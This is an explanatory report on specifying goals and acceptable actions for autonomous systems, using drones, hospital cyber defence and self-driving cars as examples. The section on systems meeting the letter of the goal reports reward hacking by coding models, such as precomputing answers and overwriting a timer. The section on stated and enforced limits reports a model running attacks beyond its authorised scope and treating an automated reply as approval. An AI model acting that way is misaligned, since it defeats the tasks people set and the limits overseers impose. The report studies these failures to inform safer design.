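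Suppose that in the same run the drone searched 99 per cent of the area by minute 30 and its battery never fell below 27 per cent. The margins are then 4 percentage points for coverage and 7 for the battery. The deadline can also have a margin, calculated with the measure of time robustness in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021). If the drone passed 95 per cent coverage at minute 27, that margin is 3 minutes.

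STL's standard method gives the whole mission the smallest margin of its parts. Here the margins are 12 metres, 7 percentage points and 4 percentage points, so the mission's margin is 4, which has no clear physical meaning because the units differ. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* suggests scaling each quantity by its known operating range. On a scale of 0 to 200 metres, the distance margin becomes 0.06, so coverage is the weakest part at 0.04. On a scale of 0 to 400 metres, the distance margin falls to 0.03 and distance is the weakest. Because the result depends on the range chosen, an engineer reviewing the flight learns more from the separate margins.

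Even the 12-metre margin needs careful interpretation. If the drone's estimate of its distance can be wrong by 15 metres, it may have broken the rule. At 15 metres per second, it would cover the margin in 0.8 seconds. The margin also reflects only the worst moment, so one second at 45 metres scores the same as ten minutes at that distance. Halder and colleagues propose a measure that combines the size of a violation with its duration.

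A computer can check a formula against thousands of simulated flights, and tools such as *RTAMT* (2020) calculate the margins while a system runs. A flight can pass these checks even if the formula doesn't capture what the team wanted. The formula above would keep the drone searching after it had found the walker, unless someone added "or walker found" to the last line. The team leader may not notice the omission. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people understand STL.

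A single formula also gives every requirement equal importance. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) notes this limitation in earlier planning methods. If the drone cannot meet all three requirements, the formula is false and does not specify which one to give up.

### Numerical rewards

A reward assigns points to outcomes, and the system looks for the behaviour with the highest total. This suits goals that are matters of degree, such as using less battery or finishing sooner, and it gives a learning program a score to improve. The drawback is that the system has reason to break any rule when doing so gains more points than the penalty takes away.

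Suppose the drone earns 100 points for finishing within 25 minutes and loses 60 for one incursion, meaning a pass within 50 metres of the crowd. The route around the crowd takes 28 minutes and the shortcut takes 24. Leaving aside any points that both routes earn, the totals are:

Around the crowd: 0
Shortcut: 100 − 60 = 40

Breaking the rule is the best choice under this reward. Because the fault is in the reward values, a better planner would only break the rule more reliably.

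Raising the penalty to 150 deters the drone from a shortcut that is certain to cause an incursion, but not from every shortcut that risks one. If the shortcut has a 50 per cent chance of an incursion, the expected penalty is 75 points and the drone still gains 25 points on average. To deter it from taking a 1 per cent chance, the penalty has to exceed 10,000 points. At that level, even a 1-in-500 chance of an incursion on the careful route carries an expected penalty of 20 points. If completing the search earns fewer than 20 points, the drone scores best by staying on the ground.

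Weights that work on one flight may fail on another, because the time a shortcut saves depends on the terrain and the crowd. Halder and colleagues describe weights as highly dependent on the scenario, easy to misinterpret and laborious to tune. A team can check its weights by writing out a dozen possible flights, including some designed to exploit the reward, and comparing the reward's ranking with its own. In the example, the team would have ranked the shortcut last.

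### Ranked rules

Ranking the rules removes the need to decide how much safety a gain in speed is worth. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule in a "rulebook" measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. When the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next only if they tie. Mathematicians call this method lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

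When distance from the crowd ranks first, the drone's shortcut loses on the first comparison, however fast it is. The rules can themselves be STL formulas. Halder and colleagues illustrate this with a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle. The best of their five example paths leaves the lane to pass and then returns, because the rule against collisions ranks highest and another rule requires the car to get back into its lane eventually.

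Censi and colleagues look closely at what a system should do when it has to break a rule. If a rule records only whether a car has broken a 45 km/h speed limit, a car that has already exceeded the limit gains nothing by slowing down. They suggest measuring how long the car stays above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash still brakes as hard as it can.

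A ranking can also produce choices that many people would dispute. In one of their experiments, the researchers fed the planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was moving at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop (9.5² ÷ 7). With one rule against all collisions, the planner swerved into the other lane, where the car had more room to slow before hitting the vehicle there. When the researchers ranked collisions that would be the car's fault above those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle travelling the wrong way, which reduced its liability but made the impact faster.

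Censi and colleagues argue that regulators should set such priorities after public debate, rather than engineers choosing them alone. Their production cars used about 15 rules, but they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. The only ranking they considered settled was that human safety comes first. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, likewise offers its rankings only as reference points, because different driving situations call for different priorities.

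### When the top rule cannot be met

Suppose the festival crowd spreads out during the search until every way home passes within 50 metres of someone. If the distance rule is yes-or-no, every route fails it equally and the lower-priority rules decide between them. The drone may then fly directly over the crowd because that route is quickest. If the rule instead measures how close the drone comes to people, the planner will choose the route that stays farthest from them.

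Strict ranking then gives the battery almost no influence. A route that passes people at 41 metres beats one at 40 metres, even if the first leaves 3 per cent of the charge and the second leaves 25. The extra metre hardly matters, while a drone that loses power near a crowd could injure someone. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), which uses lexicographic ranking for a different problem, describes a common remedy: treat small differences as ties. Someone has to choose the size of the tolerance, and comparing options two at a time can then produce a circle. With a tolerance of 2 metres, consider these routes:

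| Route | Closest pass | Battery left |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 41 m | 3% |
| B | 39.5 m | 15% |
| C | 38 m | 25% |

B beats A on battery because their distances tie, and C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C on distance, so no route is best.

Wongpiromsarn avoids such circles by giving each rule a fixed threshold of acceptable risk. The planner counts only the excess, max(risk − threshold, 0), so all options below the threshold tie. If the team accepts a 1 per cent chance of an incursion, a route with a 0.9 per cent chance ties with one at 0.2 per cent, and the planner can use the battery rule to choose between them. The method also lets a planner compare routes while other people's actions are still uncertain, whereas the original rulebooks applied only to complete outcomes.

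The threshold stops helping when no route can meet it. In Wongpiromsarn's *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), the planner then minimises the risk under the top rule and uses lower rules only to choose among the remaining options. It prefers a route with a 3 per cent chance of an incursion to one with a 3.1 per cent chance, whatever happens to the battery. The planner therefore returns to strict ranking in emergencies, when the lower rules may matter most.

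The rescue team can reduce the problem by ranking the harm it wants to prevent. The 50-metre limit and the battery reserve both protect people on the ground, so the top rule could be to minimise expected injury to people, taking both distance and charge into account. That would stop the drone from using most of its battery to gain one metre of distance. However, the rule requires an estimate of how likely each route is to injure someone, which is harder to obtain and check than a distance.

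### Systems that met the letter of the goal

Reward hacking is behaviour that satisfies a measure of success without achieving the measure's purpose. The best recent measurements come from AI models doing programming tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on a set of research tasks called RE-Bench. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs, or 30.4 per cent. When asked to make a script run faster, o3 reward hacked in all 21 runs, for example by computing the answer in advance and storing it so that the script appeared very fast. On another task, it sometimes overwrote the timer that measured its speed.

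METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on another set of tasks. On RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring function, which may have made loopholes easier to find. METR notes that harder tasks or different supporting software could also explain the gap.

Clearer instructions may not be enough to stop a system from cheating. In a small replication, *Reproducing METR’s RE-Bench reward hacking results*, the language model o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs on one task, and clarifying the instructions did not help. Adding an instruction that said more about the situation reduced the cheating to 3 of 10 runs. Another language model judged which runs counted as cheating, and ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

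Reward hacking rates reported in 2026 vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from zero, for models including Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But *SpecBench* (2026) recorded reward hacking by Claude Opus 4.5 in 84 per cent of cases on a set of tasks called Kernel-Bench. The two papers used different tasks and different tests for a hack, so a low rate on one benchmark is weak evidence that a model will keep to the purpose of a new mission. Across its models, *SpecBench* found average rates of 78.5 per cent on Kernel-Bench and 44.1 per cent on a second set of tasks. A countermeasure called retrospection cut the Kernel-Bench average to 59.1 per cent in its best version, but the same version raised the average on the second set to 64.8 per cent.

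Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every coding model tested looked for an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems. A buyer who tests a system only on easy missions could therefore miss this behaviour.

Reward hacking can also distort measurements of a system's ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. METR was estimating the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, though METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure. OpenAI's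 communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication.

### Why speed makes a bad specification harder to correct

A supervisor often discovers a mistake in the specification only after the system has started to act on it. The number of actions it takes before a correction is roughly:

Actions before correction = actions per second × seconds needed to correct

If the supervisor needs 10 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and send a new instruction, a system that acts once every 5 seconds takes two more actions in that time. A system that acts 100 times a second takes 1,000, or 500 if the supervisor reacts twice as fast. At 15 metres per second, the drone would travel 150 metres in those 10 seconds, three times the distance it was supposed to keep from the crowd.

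People can take even longer to notice the problem, because a system that exploits a bad measure appears to be succeeding. The supervisor of a drone with the faulty reward would see a search ahead of schedule and a rising score. In *SpecBench*, the gap between the measured score and real performance widened as agents took more steps. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that models often needed several games to discover a loophole, but once they had cheated, they were much more likely to cheat again. That result comes from three models, and two others did not cheat in the same test. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a faster system will find the loophole sooner and use it more often before anyone intervenes.

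These mistakes are easiest to find before launch. The rescue team can replay simulated flights slowly, rank them by hand and compare that ranking with the one produced by the formula, reward or rulebook. The set should include a flight that follows the written instructions but defeats their purpose, and one in which the drone cannot meet the top rule. During the mission, the drone could also hover for 30 seconds after searching the first tenth of the area while the team checks its pictures and route. That pause would use less than 2 per cent of the 30 minutes. An airbag controller has no time for such a check, so engineers can correct its instructions only before or after a crash.

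## Defining which actions are acceptable

The search drone's specification lets it choose its route freely but requires it to ask before leaving the marked area. That rule is enough for a machine that can only fly, take pictures and land. Software that defends a hospital's computers can slow network traffic, disconnect machines, close accounts and change settings on thousands of devices, and a mistake with some of these actions could injure a patient. Before the software starts, someone has to decide which actions it may take without asking. Its action envelope is the set of those actions, with the bounds and conditions on each.

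### Building the envelope

The designers begin by listing everything the system is able to do. The list should include doing nothing, since leaving an infected computer connected also has consequences. For each action they then record:

- its preconditions, meaning the facts the system must confirm before it acts
- its bounds, such as how large, how long and how often
- whether anyone can reverse it, and how quickly
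- the worst credible harm if the action is a mistake
- the authority it requires, meaning who has to approve it, if anyone

The worst credible harm is the worst outcome that a well-informed critic would take seriously. Disconnecting an office computer usually delays a few emails, but the worst credible harm might be that a receptionist cannot look up a patient's allergies.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) uses similar criteria to decide how much autonomy AI should have when it writes, defends and tests software: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure. Adversarial exposure matters for any system with opponents. For example, if a hospital's software locks an account after ten failed logins, an attacker can lock out every doctor by typing wrong passwords.

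Each entry in a list of acceptable actions should name the action's effect, because the size of an action is a poor guide to its harm. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that operate ordinary software, points out that two sets of actions can look equally capable and still differ in how much damage they can do, how easily people can audit them and whether anyone can undo them. A single click can confirm a destructive operation, so a reviewer can judge the entry "delete a patient record" but not "click a button". The survey also warns that a short delay between checking and acting can make the check out of date, so the system should confirm the preconditions again when it acts.

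Designers easily overstate reversibility, because they ask whether the system can undo the action when they should ask whether anyone can undo the harm. A mistake is reversible in the useful sense only if:

Time to notice it + time to undo it < time until the harm becomes permanent

Suppose the software wrongly disconnects an office computer. If the user calls the help desk after 20 minutes and reconnection takes 2 minutes, the user loses 22 minutes of work. If the computer belongs to a laboratory and a surgeon needs a blood result within 10 minutes, a 22-minute delay is too long, even though the technical steps are identical.

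The designers can then place each action in one of three classes: take at once, ask first or never. An action belongs in the "never" class if no benefit the system could plausibly achieve would justify it, or if nobody in the organisation has the authority to permit it. The system may take an action at once if it can check the preconditions itself, people can reverse a mistake in time, and the owner has accepted the worst credible harm in advance. Most other actions belong in the "ask first" class. Inflating an airbag is an exception, because it is irreversible but cannot wait for approval. Engineers can let an airbag inflate at once only because they have already studied how often it fires wrongly and what harm that does.

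An "ask first" entry also has to specify whom to ask, how long to wait, what to do meanwhile and what to do if nobody answers. Without those details, an action that must happen within three seconds is in practice forbidden, because no one will approve it in time. Asking is worth the delay only if the person can judge the case better than the system can.

One system's actions can fall into different classes. Ghanem cites the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US research agency DARPA, in which programs working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted patches for 68 per cent of those they found. A hospital could let such a program search a copy of its code freely, because this does no harm. The contest results are much weaker support for letting it install patches on a live server without approval, since a faulty patch could stop a service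 that wards depend on.

### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

A designer can define the envelope of acceptable actions by listing either the allowed actions or the forbidden ones. A list of forbidden actions lets through any action that nobody thought of, whereas a list of allowed actions blocks it.

Suppose the search drone carries a loudspeaker so that the team can talk to the walker. Its rules forbid it to come within 50 metres of the crowd. A capable planning program might discover that a loud siren drives people off the path, which opens a shortcut that satisfies the distance rule. The team didn't prohibit frightening the crowd because they never thought of it. If they had allowed the drone only to fly, photograph, transmit, land and, after finding the walker, play one recorded message, the siren would have been outside the envelope.

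A list of prohibited actions works less well the more inventive the system is. In METR's tests, o3 overwrote the timer, which a rule against storing answers in advance would not have covered. The list would also have to cover harmful combinations of actions. A program with 50 basic commands can arrange them into more than 300 million sequences of five (50⁵), too many for anyone to check for harmful ones.

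A missing prohibition may go unnoticed until it causes damage, whereas a useful action missing from the allowed list is noticed when the system stops or asks for help and its users complain. Leaving out a useful action can still be serious in an emergency that the designers did not foresee, so listing only allowed actions has the greatest drawbacks where conditions vary most.

A list of allowed actions gives little protection if its entries are too broad. An entry such as "run a command" covers almost anything a computer can do. Prohibitions are still useful within a permitted area. For example, software that may disconnect computers can be prohibited from disconnecting those in operating theatres. A prohibition can also name an outcome, such as interrupting the network link to a patient monitor. This covers every way of causing the outcome, including unforeseen ones, but only as far as the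 system can predict the effects of its actions.

### A worked example from cyber defence

The table shows four entries for software that protects a group of hospitals. A host is a single computer on the network. The figures are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to set its own from its records.

| Action | Preconditions | Bounds | Time to undo | Worst credible harm | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
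| Limit traffic from one outside address | Traffic at 10 times its normal level for 5 seconds | Not below the normal level; ends after 10 minutes | Seconds | A clinic's urgent scans arrive late | Take at once |
| Isolate one host (an office computer) | Two independent detectors agree | 30 minutes each; at most 3 in any hour | 2 minutes | A receptionist cannot see a patient's allergies | Take at once |
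| Isolate a hospital network | Attack spreading between departments; wards ready to work without the network | Named departments only; links for critical care stay up | Minutes for the network, but no one can undo missed treatment | A patient dies | Ask the duty manager first |
| Act on a third party's machine | None would be enough | None | Unknown | Damage to another victim, such as a second hospital | Never |

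The conditions for isolating a computer from the network should depend on what the computer does. Agreement between two detectors may be enough to isolate an office computer, but isolating a laboratory server belongs in the "ask first" class. The software therefore needs an accurate register of what each computer does. If someone moves an office computer to a ward and forgets to update the register, the software may disconnect it immediately, even though it now supports patient care.

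Isolating a whole hospital network can stop an attack but also harm patients. The duty manager has to weigh the harm from the attack against the harm from isolation, which requires knowing whether surgery is under way and whether the wards have paper records. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should be able to isolate compromised systems while maintaining critical services. This depends on the network's design. If billing and intensive care share the same connections, the permitted actions cannot include isolating billing alone, and the manager has to disconnect both or neither.

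The machine that appears to be attacking the hospital may belong to another victim and be under the attacker's control. The defending software cannot determine what else that machine does, so it cannot estimate the worst credible harm from acting against it or ensure that the harm could be reversed. The hospital also has no authority to accept that harm on the owner's behalf. The software can still block the machine's traffic at the hospital's network boundary and draft a report to the machine's owner.

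### Limits on the total

An envelope that checks each action separately can permit a series of actions whose combined result it would forbid as a single action. Suppose the hospital has 400 office computers, and the software may isolate any one of them immediately but needs permission to isolate the network. If it isolates one computer every 2 seconds, it will disconnect all 400 in 13 minutes and 20 seconds without requesting permission. A fault in its detectors could cause this as easily as a real attack.

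A trading program limited to £10,000 per order can still spend £10 million in a second if it sends 1,000 orders.

The limit of three isolations in any hour closes this gap for office computers if the software counts over the previous 60 minutes. If the counter resets on the hour, the software could isolate three computers at 10:59 and three more at 11:00. Several programs must also share one counter, because twenty copies of the software with separate allowances of three could isolate 60 computers.

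Limiting the number of actions of one type may not limit the total harm. Cutting a computer's traffic almost to zero or locking its user's account has nearly the same effect as isolating the computer. It is more reliable to limit the effect itself, such as the number of staff who cannot reach patient records for any reason.

The chance of harm also grows with the number of isolations. If each isolation has an independent 1 per cent chance of interrupting someone's care, the chance of at least one interruption is about 3 per cent for three isolations and about 63 per cent for 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An owner who accepts the risk of one isolation has therefore not accepted the risk of 100.

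If the limit is low, an attacker can trigger three false alarms to use up the hour's allowance and then attack a fourth computer. The hospital can make the software request approval once it reaches the limit, but that helps only if someone is on duty to answer. The limit is therefore a compromise between damage from the defence and damage from the attack, and the right number may be higher at night, when fewer office computers are in use.

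### A safe following distance as an envelope

For some actions, engineers can define the limits of acceptable behavior mathematically. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, did this for driving in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into formulas: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, give right of way even to those who should have yielded, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as forbidding aggressive driving but permitting assertive driving.

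The rule against hitting someone from behind sets a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---:|
| d | Minimum gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car | to be found |
| v | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s |
| u | Speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| ρ (rho) | Response time of the rear car, until it brakes | 1.5 s or 0.1 s |
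| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during its response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Least braking that the rear car then applies | 6 m/s² |
| B | Hardest braking that the rear car expects of the front car | 8 m/s² |

If the answer is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The formula assumes the worst case within these limits. The front car brakes as hard as B allows, while the rear car speeds up throughout its response time and then brakes only as hard as it must. For two cars at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the parts are:

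| Part of the gap | ρ = 1.5 s | ρ = 0.1 s |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distance at 30 m/s before braking | 45.00 m | 3.00 m |
| Extra distance from speeding up | 2.25 m | 0.01 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 90.75 m | 76.00 m |
| Front car's braking distance | −56.25 m | −56.25 m |
| **Minimum gap** | **81.75 m** | **22.76 m** |

Cutting the response time from 1.5 to 0.1 seconds shortens the required gap by 59 metres. Responding even faster saves very little, because an instant response still needs a gap of 18.75 metres, which comes entirely from the difference between the two cars' braking. The response time has to cover the whole sequence from sensing to braking. If the computer responds in 0.1 seconds but the brakes need another 0.3 to reach the required force, the gap should be about 35 metres.

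While the gap is at least d, this rule places no limit on the rear car. Once the gap falls below d, the car may accelerate by no more than a during the response time. It must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this procedure never hits the car in front if the assumptions hold, because each dangerous period begins from a safe gap and the formula guarantees enough room to avoid a collision. With several cars nearby, the software calculates the acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest.

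*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for the lengthwise direction with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. The proof shows that the rule follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions are true on a given road.

### What the formula assumes

The calculation depends heavily on B, which the rear car cannot measure. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 45 metres instead of 56.25. The rear car then has 11.25 metres too little room to stop and, in the worst case, hits the front car at about 42 km/h. A shorter response time does not help, because the calculation lets a car that responds faster follow more closely.

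Raising B makes this crash less likely but lengthens every gap. If B is raised without limit, the car treats all traffic ahead as if it could stop instantly, and the gap for a 1.5-second response rises to 138 metres. Other drivers would constantly move into a gap that large. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that the formula can also err in the opposite direction from the hard-braking case, overestimating the distance a car needs to avoid a collision in near misses.

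The values vary between models. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes one that follows UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. It assumes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 metres per second squared for the car behind, hard braking of 7 metres per second squared for the car in front, and a gap of 2 metres at standstill. At 30 metres per second, its formula gives a comfortable gap of about 73 metres. Standard 2846 from the engineering standards body IEEE (2022) sets out a minimum set of assumptions about other road users. It excludes errors of perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. An amendment published in May (IEEE, 2026) adds scenarios and kinds of road user.

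Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the original formula misses some collisions because it compares only where the cars finally stop. For example, a car that can always brake at 8 metres per second squared might be following a heavy lorry that can manage only 4. If both are travelling at 30 metres per second, the car responds in 1.5 seconds and the other values are as before, the formula gives a minimum gap of 2.8 metres. But the car closes on the lorry by 16.9 metres before its speed falls to the lorry's, so it would hit the lorry long before either stopped. The original proof assumed that the car behind has the weaker brakes. Koopman and colleagues add a condition for when it has the stronger brakes, and their version gives the correct gap of 16.9 metres.

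They also list reasons why a car may lack an accurate estimate of its braking ability. Hot brakes, worn tyres, ice and a downhill slope reduce it, and a tyre that is already turning the car has less grip left for stopping. Assuming the worst combination everywhere would make the car so cautious that few people would want to use it. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating conditions into small zones, such as dry level road or icy hills, and proving the rule separately for each. The car could still identify the wrong zone.

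*VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the gap continuously. It limits the car's assumed braking to the road's friction coefficient multiplied by gravity, and adds a margin that grows as visibility gets worse. On a road with a coefficient of 0.4, the assumed braking falls to about 3.9 metres per second squared. With a 1.5-second response and no visibility margin, the gap grows from 82 to about 130 metres if the front car can still brake at 8 metres per second squared. The envelope then fits the conditions better, but a wrong estimate of the road surface makes the gap unsafe.

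### Crashes without blame

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is designed so that a car never causes an accident, though it may still be involved in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop one of them from hitting it, and that a car could avoid all such situations only by staying in the car park. Under RSS, responsibility for an accident therefore lies with whichever road user departed from the prescribed response.

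This rule produces some uncomfortable results. In the crash at 42 km/h, the front car is responsible because it exceeded the braking limit, even if its driver was trying not to hit a child. A car that mistakes a plastic bag for an obstacle and brakes at 8 metres per second squared stays within the limit, so a driver who is following too closely and runs into it is responsible. A company could therefore satisfy the rule with a car that brakes needlessly and gets hit from behind more often than human drivers do.

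*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that the model can also assign blame to a car for breaking the rule when doing so helped someone else. An example might be a driver who moves partly out of the lane to shield a fallen cyclist.

The difference between avoiding blame and taking care is clearest in cases involving pedestrians. In one example from the 2017 paper, a pedestrian stands at a crossing facing a red light while a car approaches on green. The car is allowed to travel at normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out when it is too close to stop, it is not responsible for hitting them.

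Suppose the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, and the car responds in half a second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 14 metres per second (50 km/h), it hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h. At 8 metres per second (29 km/h), it stops more than 2 metres short of the pedestrian. The rule for this crossing allows either speed, but a considerate driver who saw children at the kerb would slow down. An engineer can add a lower speed near children to the envelope, but must first recognise that avoiding blame was too weak a goal.

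### What numbers capture badly

A formula can define a safe gap because the gap depends on speeds and distances. Other limits depend on an action's purpose and on what the people nearby are trying to do.

The proportionality rule in the laws of war, for example, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose a planning program may not propose any strike expected to kill more than two civilians. If a strike on an empty lorry and a strike on a launcher that is firing on a town were each expected to kill one civilian, this limit would treat them alike, although the military advantage is very different. Adding a score for military advantage would require someone to decide how many civilian lives a launcher is worth, and the score could change within minutes if the launcher ran out of ammunition. A number is more useful for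 deciding when to involve a person. The program could require a commander's judgement for any strike expected to harm civilians, with two expected deaths as a limit that the commander cannot waive.

Rules of engagement set out when, where and against whom armed forces may use force. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), a manufacturer's account, describes software that checks every proposed action against such rules, geofences and human authorisation. In its example, a team of drones finds a target, plans a strike and waits for a person to decide. Software can check a geofence by comparing a position with a boundary on a map. To check for "hostile intent", a common condition in rules of engagement, it would have to interpret behaviour, and the article does not explain how. Commanders may also change the rules during an operation, so a drone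 that has lost contact may follow outdated ones.

Surrender can happen in a moment and take many forms. A soldier may raise both hands, wave a cloth, drop a rifle or be too badly wounded to fight. If a detector recognises 95 per cent of these cases, a weapon that relies on it may still fire on 5 of every 100 people who have surrendered. Making the detector more sensitive would reduce that number but also give opponents more ways to fake surrender. Designers can avoid the problem by narrowing the list of permitted targets. A missile defence that may fire only at incoming missiles does not need to recognise surrender, though it must distinguish missiles from aircraft carrying people.

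Duties to bystanders often require actions that do not serve the mission. A human pilot who saw an injured cyclist outside the marked search area would report it. The search drone would have no reason to do so if its specification mentioned only the walker, and would be unable to if its envelope allowed it to transmit pictures only of the walker. The team can add "report anyone who appears to need help" to the permitted actions, because a false report does little harm. Whether the drone should abandon the search to stay with the cyclist is harder to settle in advance, so that decision belongs in the "ask first" class.

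### Stated and enforced limits

In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed attacks outside the test's stated scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The testers had switched off safeguards that normally block such activity, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. OpenAI reports that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol in its own evaluations, which were different tests, so both results can be true.

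Even a precise list of allowed actions is only an instruction until separate software blocks everything else. The "ask first" class needs enforcement too. Help Net Security reports that Astra often requested permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated the reply as approval. A safer design blocks the action until an identified person with the right authority approves that particular action. SecurityBrief UK reports that after an earlier incident in its own testing, the institute began reviewing its evaluations so that containment would not depend on a model complying with its limits.

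## Building a decision-maker that works at speed in the real world

An action envelope limits what a system may do, but the system must still choose a good action within those limits before its time budget runs out. Chess programs do this well, but they have complete information about the board, and the position doesn't change while they calculate. A machine in the physical world works from late and imperfect measurements, often on a computer it has to carry, among people or machines that respond to it.

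Sport is useful for studying this problem because opponents of known ability provide a standard of comparison. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone from Delft University of Technology that finds its way through a course of gates with a single camera. Sony AI built a table-tennis robot called Ace. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes drones trained at the University of Zurich to race in groups. Neural networks control all three systems. These networks learned by trial and error in a simulator that awards points for good results, a method called reinforcement learning.

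### Delay

Every measurement is slightly out of date by the time a machine uses it. MonoRace reached 28.23 metres per second, and its developers assumed in simulation that each picture arrived 17 milliseconds late. In that time the drone travels:

28.23 × 0.017 = 0.48 m

The gates are 1.5 metres wide inside, so in a tight turn an error of that size could put the drone into the frame. MonoRace therefore records when the camera took each picture and corrects its estimate of where the drone was at that moment. It then updates the estimate using the motion-sensor readings received since. In simulation, this reduced the typical position error from 28.9 to 10.3 centimetres.

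Delay also affects the machine's own movements. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, found that Ace's racket was up to 12.8 centimetres behind its commanded position during a swing at 22 metres per second, a lag of just under 6 milliseconds. The engineers measured the delay in each joint and added it to the simulator so that the network could learn to send commands early enough. Their model predicted the racket's position to within about half a millimetre on average, well inside their 4-millimetre target.

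The Zurich team expected the delay to vary, so they trained their networks with random delays of up to 40 milliseconds. A network trained with one fixed delay might fail when the real delay differed.

### Limited computing

A drone has to carry its computer, and a heavier computer makes it slower. The MonoRace drone weighs 966 grams and divides the work between two processors. The more powerful one handles 90 pictures a second, but it searches only the section of each picture where the software predicts the next gates will appear. The software found 36 per cent more gate corners this way than when it shrank the whole picture to the same size.

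The network that controls the motors has only three layers of 64 artificial neurons. It runs on the flight controller, a chip with a clock speed of 480 megahertz, and sends commands 500 times a second. That leaves fewer than a million clock cycles for each decision.

Most of the computing happens before the flight. The Zurich networks made 200 million decisions in training, equivalent to about 46 days of flying at 50 decisions a second, which took one graphics card 27 hours. During the races, a single desktop computer made the decisions for all the drones and sent them the commands. Ace also uses several computers that its arm does not have to carry. Of the three, only MonoRace has shown fast decisions on a computer small enough to fly.

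### Noisy and partial sensing

MonoRace's accelerometer can measure up to 16 times the acceleration due to gravity. Hard turns and vibration pushed it past that limit, and the false readings caused crashes. The Delft team added a model that predicts the drone's acceleration from the behaviour of its motors. When the sensor reading and the prediction differ by more than 22 metres per second squared, the software uses the prediction. One network crashed in two of four flights without this correction and in none of three with it. Seven flights are too few to measure the benefit, but recordings of the crashes show that the corrected estimate would have followed the drone's real path.

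Interference in the camera's cable also corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the pictures on each of ten flights. The software rejects measurements that are too far from its prediction, and the drone completed the course with half its pictures corrupted. In the flight with 75 per cent corruption, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid picture, passed through one gate and hit the next.

### Choosing under partial information

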